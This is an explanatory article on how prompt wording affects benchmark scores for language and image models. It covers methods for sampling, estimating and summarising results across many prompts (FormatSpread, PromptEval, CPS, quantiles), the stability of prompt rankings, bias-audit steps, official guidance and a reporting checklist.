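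A researcher who wants a particular result can do far more damage by choosing the model and prompt that produce it. When the human labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference for 94.4% of the hypotheses. When the human labels did show a difference, at least one combination hid it in 98.1% of cases, and at least one reversed it in 68.3%. High figures are unsurprising with up to about 100 combinations to search, but even with only the seven best models, a researcher could create a false difference for 69.7% of the hypotheses and hide a real one for 68.1%.

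These rates combine the choice of model with the choice of prompt, so they don't measure the effect of wording alone. Baumann and colleagues also report that prompt design explains less than 1% of the variation in errors that their statistical analysis could explain. Wording could still matter, because the analysis compared prompts with and without solved examples, and detailed prompts with short ones, but didn't test whether two paraphrases lead to different conclusions. It also adjusted for labelling accuracy, which depends on the prompt. On average, a model's best and worst prompts for a task differed by more than 10 points in labelling performance.

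### Sensitivity as a property of the model

One reply to these concerns is that a model's dependence on wording is part of its behaviour, so evaluators should measure it instead of averaging it away. Romanou and colleagues take this view and describe robustness as a separate dimension that average performance can't reveal.

The example with 100 questions supports them. A second model might answer the same 80 questions correctly under both prompts. Its accuracy would match the first model's under each prompt, but none of its answers would flip. Anyone who relies on individual answers, such as an employer screening job applications, has good reason to prefer the second model.

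This is a strong reason to report sensitivity alongside accuracy, but it doesn't justify presenting accuracy under one prompt as the accuracy to expect under other prompts.

A sensitivity score also needs evidence that it is valid. It should use prompt changes that the model will encounter in practice and a scoring rule that accepts right answers in every format, and it should separate the effect of wording from random variation. In Brittlebench, changes to the prompt explained more than half of the variance on MMLU and GPQA but less on the other multiple-choice tests. Romanou and colleagues suggest that many models now have similar knowledge of the subjects these two tests cover, so robustness is the main remaining difference between them. For GPQA, another plausible explanation is that models guess on its very difficult questions.

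Even the formula can mislead, because extra mistakes can lower the share of a model's variance that prompts account for. The first model in the example flips on 40 questions and is right on the other 60, so prompts account for 62.5% of its variance. Suppose a third model also flips on 40 questions, with half of them right under each prompt, but is right on only 50 of the others and wrong on 10. Its accuracy is 70% and its total variance is 0.21. Prompts still account for 0.10 of that variance, but this is now only 48% of the total. The third model therefore looks less sensitive to wording, although it changes just as many answers.

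## How should an evaluator choose, sample and report prompts?

An evaluator who wants a score to apply beyond one prompt has to decide which prompts are eligible, how many to test and how to summarise the results. Deciding this in advance stops the evaluator from picking a favourable prompt afterwards.

### Defining the pool of prompts

One strict way to keep the task the same is to vary only the formatting, according to fixed rules. Sclar and colleagues did this in FormatSpread, a tool that finds the formats with the highest and lowest accuracy. It treats a prompt as a series of fields, each with a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. Two formats are equivalent if they have the same structure and descriptors, ignoring capitalization. "Passage: {text} Answer: {text}" is equivalent to "PASSAGE - {text} ANSWER - {text}" but not to "Story: {text}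 Answer: {text}". Further rules exclude layouts that people would rarely write.

These rules make equivalence easy to defend, but they leave out synonyms and changes of sentence structure. Mizrahi and colleagues covered those by generating paraphrases with GPT-3.5. A member of their group rejected 10% of the paraphrases for the LMENTRY tasks and about 16% for BIG-bench Hard. A second person checked 375 of the paraphrases and agreed with the first on 95% for LMENTRY and 92% for BIG-bench Hard. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.77 for LMENTRY but only 0.49 for BIG-bench Hard, so it was often debatable which paraphrases were faulty.

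Evaluators may not need to check every paraphrase by hand when comparing models. The model rankings were almost the same with and without the rejected paraphrases, with an average Kendall's tau of at least 0.95, where 1 means an identical order. This result excludes one task with a probable scoring error and covers only rankings by average, best or combined performance. A faulty paraphrase is more likely to matter if the evaluator reports the lowest score, because that paraphrase may well have produced it.

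The pool should also resemble the prompts that people will use. Paraphrases from a language model are easy to produce but may be tidier than what customers type. For image models, the templates need to suit the images, since a pool that included templates for satellite images and textures lowered CLIP's accuracy on pets.

Near-duplicate prompts also skew the average, because a wording that appears in twenty slightly different versions counts twenty times. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, had ChatGPT write 10,000 versions of one prompt and kept 100 after removing those that were too similar. They leave open how to choose a pool of prompts in general.

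### Searching for the best and worst formats

Testing 100 prompts on every item costs 100 times as much as testing one, so evaluators need ways to sample. FormatSpread spends most of its budget on the formats that look most extreme:

1. Draw a random set of equivalent formats, such as 320.
2. For each format, keep a probability distribution over its possible accuracy, based on its right and wrong answers so far.
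3. Draw one random value from each distribution and pick the format with the highest value.
4. Test that format on a small batch of new items and update its distribution.
5. Repeat until half the budget is gone. Then use the other half to search for the worst format in the same way, picking the lowest value each time.

This method is called Thompson sampling. Suppose one format got 14 of its first 20 items right and another got 8. If the search began with no assumptions about accuracy, the second format would produce the higher random value only about 3% of the time. The search would therefore rarely test the second format again, but would keep testing formats whose accuracy is still uncertain.

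Sclar and colleagues treated each task as having 1,000 items, so testing 320 formats on every item would take 320,000 answers. With 51,200 answers, Thompson sampling found a spread within 1 point of the true one. Dividing the same number of answers evenly among the formats gave a spread within 4 points. A search limited to 40,000 answers cost less than $10 per task on average for GPT-3.5.

Improving a format one small change at a time would probably work less well. Sclar and colleagues tested sequences of three formats, each one small change from the last, and found that accuracy rose at both steps or fell at both in about a third of them. Random ordering would produce the same proportion, so the effect of one change is a poor guide to the effect of the next.

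### Estimating the whole distribution

The best and worst formats don't show what a typical prompt would score. Maia Polo and colleagues therefore developed PromptEval, which estimates the scores of all the prompts in a pool from a small share of the prompt-item pairs. It uses a method from educational testing, with prompts in the role of students and items in the role of exam questions. In its simplest version, called the Rasch model, the probability of a right answer to item $j$ with prompt $i$ is

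$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \beta_j)}}$$

where $\theta_i$ is how well the prompt works and $\beta_j$ is how difficult the item is. A prompt with $\theta = 1$ has a 73% chance of success on an item with difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on one with difficulty 2. A wrong answer to the harder item therefore counts less against the prompt.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose pairs to test so that each prompt and each item appears about equally often.
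2. Fit the values of $\theta$ and $\beta$ to the results, which takes seconds on a laptop.
3. Estimate each prompt's score from its real results on the tested items and its predicted results on the others.
4. Sort the estimated scores and read off the median or any other quantile.

For $J$ items, the estimate in step 3 is

$$\hat{S}_i = \frac{1}{J}\left(\sum_{\text{tested } j} Y_{ij} + \sum_{\text{untested } j} \hat{P}_{ij}\right)$$

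where $Y_{ij}$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

With 175 prompts and only 200 answers, most prompts get a single item, which is too little to judge them by their own results. More advanced versions of PromptEval also use features of the prompt's text, such as its embedding, so that results for one prompt inform the estimates for similar ones, and these versions did best overall. Across three benchmarks, 200 answers per task were usually enough to estimate the median accurately, but estimating the extremes took more. Maia Polo and colleagues estimate that covering 100 or more prompts takes two to four times as much computation as testing one.

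The Rasch model assumes that a better prompt raises the chance of a correct answer on every item. In practice, one prompt often does better than another on some items and worse on others. PromptEval can still estimate overall scores well, but it isn't suited to predicting which individual answers will change.

Maia Polo and colleagues also tested 15 open models on MMLU with 100 templates each. Overall accuracy varied relatively little across templates, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct always came first. Within single subjects, however, the gap between the best and worst templates averaged around 10 points for most models. Some of that gap is due to chance, because subjects average only about 250 questions. Even so, a stable overall score is weak evidence that a model will be stable on one subject.

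### Choosing a summary

Mizrahi and colleagues propose three main measures. If $a_i$ is a model's accuracy with prompt $i$, written as a fraction, and there are $n$ prompts, they are

$$\text{MaxP} = \max_i a_i, \qquad \text{AvgP} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i a_i$$

$$\text{CPS} = \text{MaxP} \times \big(1 - (\text{MaxP} - \text{AvgP})\big)$$

CPS stands for combined performance score. The part in brackets, called saturation, is high when the average is close to the maximum. A classifier that scores 0.74, 0.79, 0.80, 0.81 and 0.86 with five prompts has a maximum of 0.86, an average of 0.80, a saturation of 0.94 and a CPS of 0.81.

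The choice of measure can change the conclusion. On an LMENTRY task about rhymes, Falcon-Instruct-7B and Vicuna-13B tied for the highest maximum score across prompts, 0.74, but their averages were only 0.17 and 0.15. They would suit a developer who can find and keep the right prompt, but not users who write their own.

Mizrahi and colleagues recommend CPS for choosing a model for a platform with many tasks. However, CPS can give the better model a lower score. Suppose model A scores 50% with nine prompts and 80% with a tenth, which gives a CPS of 0.584. If model B scores 50% with the same nine prompts but 95% with the tenth, its CPS is only 0.565. Reporting the average and the maximum separately avoids this problem.

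Maia Polo and colleagues suggest quantiles instead. The median describes typical performance, the 95% quantile describes what an expert prompt writer might achieve, and the 5% quantile describes what an inexperienced user might get. The table shows which summary suits each common use.

| Use | Main figure | Also needed |
|---|---|---|
| A product with one fixed prompt | Accuracy of that prompt on new items | How many prompts the developer tried |
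| A general comparison of models | Average over a shared pool | How often the order of the models changes |
| A service whose users write their own prompts | Median and 5% quantile | Where the prompts came from |
| An estimate of what a model can achieve | Accuracy of the best prompt on new items | The search budget for each model |

Sclar and colleagues agree that one format can be enough for someone building a product. But they advise testing several formats for any standard model the product is compared with, since an unlucky format could make that model look worse than it is.

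For comparisons during training, using several prompts seems to matter more than how the evaluator combines them. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) judged evaluation methods by whether scores rose as training went on, stood out from chance and ranked models consistently. Methods with a single prompt won only 37% of comparisons for 26 small models and 35% for three larger ones. Choosing between the average and the maximum across prompts made little difference. These criteria measure how informative a score is, but not whether it is valid.

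### One prompt for all models, or the best for each?

If every model gets the same prompt, none benefits from extra work on its prompt. However, a format that suits one model often doesn't suit another, so Sclar and colleagues argue that an arbitrary common format can distort the comparison.

*Best Practice*, a July 2026 guide for outside evaluators, was published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. The network recommends marking all models' answers by the same criteria, but says that whether the models should also get the same prompt depends on the goal. If the goal is to find out what a model can do, a failure with an unsuitable prompt is poor evidence that it lacks the ability.

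But letting each model use its best prompt can also be unfair. The highest score tends to rise with the number of prompts tried, so a developer that tries 200 prompts on its own model and 10 on a rival's will favour its own. As Khlaut and colleagues object, a model may also do best with a prompt that copies its training text. A shared pool of prompts is therefore better for claims about models in general. For claims about the highest achievable accuracy, evaluators should try the same number of prompts on each model.

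If a language model marks the answers, evaluators should choose its prompt with the same care. Maia Polo and colleagues tried 100 prompts for GPT-4o-mini as the judge of four models with similar abilities, and the order of the four changed with 36% of the prompts. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) found that the effect of a prompting strategy depended heavily on which of four open models was the judge. It also found that the strategy with the most consistent scores across languages was not the one that agreed best with people. Evaluators should therefore check the judge and its prompt together against human marks, rather than choose a prompt just because its scores are stable.

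### Choosing a prompt on separate data

An evaluator who picks the prompt that scores best on the test items and then reports that score will overstate the prompt's accuracy. The International Network calls this kind of reuse one of the most common and consequential mistakes in finding out what a model can do. As a starting point, it suggests using two to five items for exploration, 70% to 80% of the items for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final test, with no overlap between the sets.

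This split makes the final score less precise. At 80% accuracy, testing on 200 items instead of 1,000 raises the standard error from 1.3 points to 2.8. The network notes that the number of items in each set matters more than the percentages, so an evaluator with many items can keep more of them for the final test.

*Validation-Guided Prompt Selection for Differential Morphing Attack Detection* (2026) shows how to separate prompt selection from testing. The task is to detect face photographs that blend two people. A program wrote 50 prompts, and the researchers ranked them on pictures of people who don't appear in the test. They fixed their choice before the test and compared it with a hand-written prompt on the same test pictures. The paper also states that the method uses labels, so the result isn't zero-shot in the strictest sense.

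Evaluators can save money by testing only some of the candidate prompts. *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) describes a search method that chooses which prompts to test in full and never uses the test scores. Testing 20 prompts on 200 separate items requires 4,000 answers, in addition to writing the candidates and running the final test.

Mizrahi and colleagues tested OpenAI models by trying all the paraphrases on 10 items, then the best 100 on another 10, and then the best 10 on the rest. With 175 paraphrases and 100 items, this takes 3,550 answers instead of 17,500. But a score from 10 items has a standard error of up to 16 points, so the first round could easily eliminate the best prompt.

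### How stable is the winning prompt?

Even 200 items are often too few to identify the best prompt reliably. In *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, Du, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested 20 prompts, none with solved examples, on three small open models. They ranked the prompts on five random subsets each of GSM8K and MMLU. The table shows the results for subsets of 200 items. The correlation is the average Spearman correlation between the rankings from two subsets.

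| Model | GSM8K: correlation | GSM8K: different winners | MMLU: correlation | MMLU: different winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.88 | 3 of 5 | 0.60 | 5 of 5 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.91 | 3 of 5 | 0.82 | 3 of 5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.67 | 3 of 5 | 0.86 | 4 of 5 |

For Mistral on MMLU, a different prompt ranked first in every subset. Even for Phi-3-mini on GSM8K, where the correlation was 0.91, three different prompts ranked first across five subsets. Du and colleagues explain that bad prompts consistently ranked low, while the order of the good ones changed. Choosing the wrong top prompt may therefore reduce accuracy only slightly, but the result doesn't justify calling one prompt the best.

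They also tested a more cautious rule that penalises prompts with variable scores. For a prompt with average score $\bar{s}_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ over $K$ subsets, the rule uses

$$\text{LCB}_i = \bar{s}_i - z\,\frac{\sigma_i}{\sqrt{K}}$$

where $z$ sets the size of the penalty. The evaluator chooses the prompt with the highest result, called the lower confidence bound. Du and colleagues chose prompts on four subsets and tested them on the fifth. Across 18 combinations of model, task and subset size, the rule did better than the plain average in six, worse in four and the same in eight. The largest gain, from 22.8% to 31.2% for Qwen on GSM8K, came from subsets of only 50 items and varied widely between them. This is weak evidence for the rule. Testing more items is a surer way to separate close candidates.

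### Reporting an ensemble and single prompts

*A Disease-Centric Vision-Language Foundation Model for Precision Oncology in Kidney Cancer* shows how to report more than one summary for an image model. Its model, RenalCLIP, classifies kidney tumours on CT scans. The researchers combined 20 templates with five names per class to make 100 prompts for each class, and scored the model in two ways.

The first score comes from an ensemble of 100 prompts per class. For each scan, the program takes the highest similarity to any of a class's prompts instead of averaging their embeddings. On a public collection of scans, RenalCLIP reached an AUROC of 73.0 for telling malignant from benign tumours, compared with 66.4 for Merlin and 60.5 for CT-CLIP.

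For the second score, the program draws one prompt at random for each class, tests that pair on all the scans and repeats this 1,000 times. The mean estimates how well a random pair performs, and the 95% interval shows how much the score varies with the choice of pair.

Ensemble and single-prompt scores can favour different models. The researchers compared the full RenalCLIP with a version whose text encoder had no special training on kidney reports. The full model did better with the ensemble, but the other version did slightly better with random single prompts, which the ensemble score alone would not have shown. The researchers suggest that the text training may have made the full model more sensitive to phrasing.

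The random draws probably overstate the variation users would see, because the two prompts in a pair can come from different templates. Most people would use one template and change only the class name. Drawing one template for both classes would give a more realistic interval.

### Extra steps for bias audits

Varying the template isn't enough for a bias audit, because other parts of the prompt can create or hide a gap between groups. An evaluator should also vary or record:

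- **Class names.** Use several names for each class and check that they mean the same for every group, unlike "base" in pictures of men and women.
- **The label set.** Repeat the test with other plausible labels, since adding "child" greatly reduced the offensive labels that CLIP gave to young children.
- **Neutral alternatives.** Include an option such as "a person" or "not enough information", and measure how strongly each group matches a neutral prompt.
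- **Refusals.** Report how often the model refuses for each group and wording, separately from the bias in the answers it gives.

The evaluator should calculate the gap between groups for each prompt and keep its sign. If men do 5 points better with one prompt and women do 5 points better with another, the average gap is zero, but the average size of the gap is 5 points. Reporting both gaps shows that the direction depends on the wording. Sclar and colleagues likewise recommend reporting a range when studying bias.

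Combining ten templates, three sets of class names and two label sets makes 60 versions of the test. With a language model, an evaluator can draw one version at random for each item, as long as every group gets the same mix.

### What official guidance covers

In January 2026, NIST published a first draft of voluntary guidelines, NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, and invited comments until March 31. There was no sign of a final version by early December. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the draft's advice on setting objectives, running tests and reporting results, but doesn't discuss prompt wording.

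The International Network's guide builds on the draft and gives more advice on prompts. It recommends that prompts resemble real use as far as is practical. Evaluators should record every change to a prompt, the reason for it and its effect. They should store the prompt templates with the results and read the model's replies to look for refusals and formatting errors. The guide also describes settling the research plan before collecting data (preregistration) as best practice.

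However, the guide doesn't recommend testing several equivalent wordings or reporting how much the score varies between them. It advises running each item several times, but repeating the same prompt measures only random variation. An evaluator could follow all this advice and still publish the accuracy of a single prompt with a misleadingly narrow interval. The guide also excludes tests of how likely a model is to behave in certain ways, so it offers little help with bias audits.

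### A reporting checklist and its cost

A report on a zero-shot classifier should state:

- the claim that the score should support, and the population of prompts it covers
- the full text of every prompt, including the class names, label set and answer format
- who wrote the prompts, and how someone checked that they describe the same task
- how many prompts the evaluator tried, including discarded ones, and which data they used to choose among them
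- the scoring rule, and for a language-model judge, its prompt and its agreement with people
- the average, the spread and an interval that includes variation between prompts
- for comparisons, how often the order of the models changes
- for bias audits, the gap and the refusal rate for each group under each prompt

The scoring rule belongs on the list because using several prompts doesn't make up for differences in scoring. Qian and colleagues compared two set-ups that both took the maximum over several prompts but differed in answer format, scoring and how they combined tasks. They ranked six Norwegian models in largely opposite orders (Kendall's tau −0.6).

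Most of the checklist takes only the time needed to write it down. Running more prompts adds the most work. The table shows roughly how many answers a language model would have to give for a test with 1,000 items.

| Design | Answers | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 1,000 | Accuracy with that prompt |
| PromptEval with 100 prompts | 2,000 to 4,000 | The distribution of scores |
| 20 candidates on 200 separate items, then the winner on all 1,000 | 5,000 | Accuracy of a well-chosen prompt |
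| Ten prompts on every item | 10,000 | The average and rough spread |
| FormatSpread with 320 formats | 40,000 to 51,200 | The best and worst formats |

Extra prompts are almost free for CLIP and similar models, but they can be expensive for language models that reason at length.

An evaluator can improve on a single-prompt test without collecting more answers by randomly assigning one of ten prompts to each of the 1,000 items. In the earlier example with 80% accuracy, this would lower the standard error of the average over prompts from about 2.4 points to 1.4. Each prompt gets only about 100 items, too few to rank the prompts, but the score no longer depends on a single wording. When comparing models, the evaluator should give each item the same prompt for every model.
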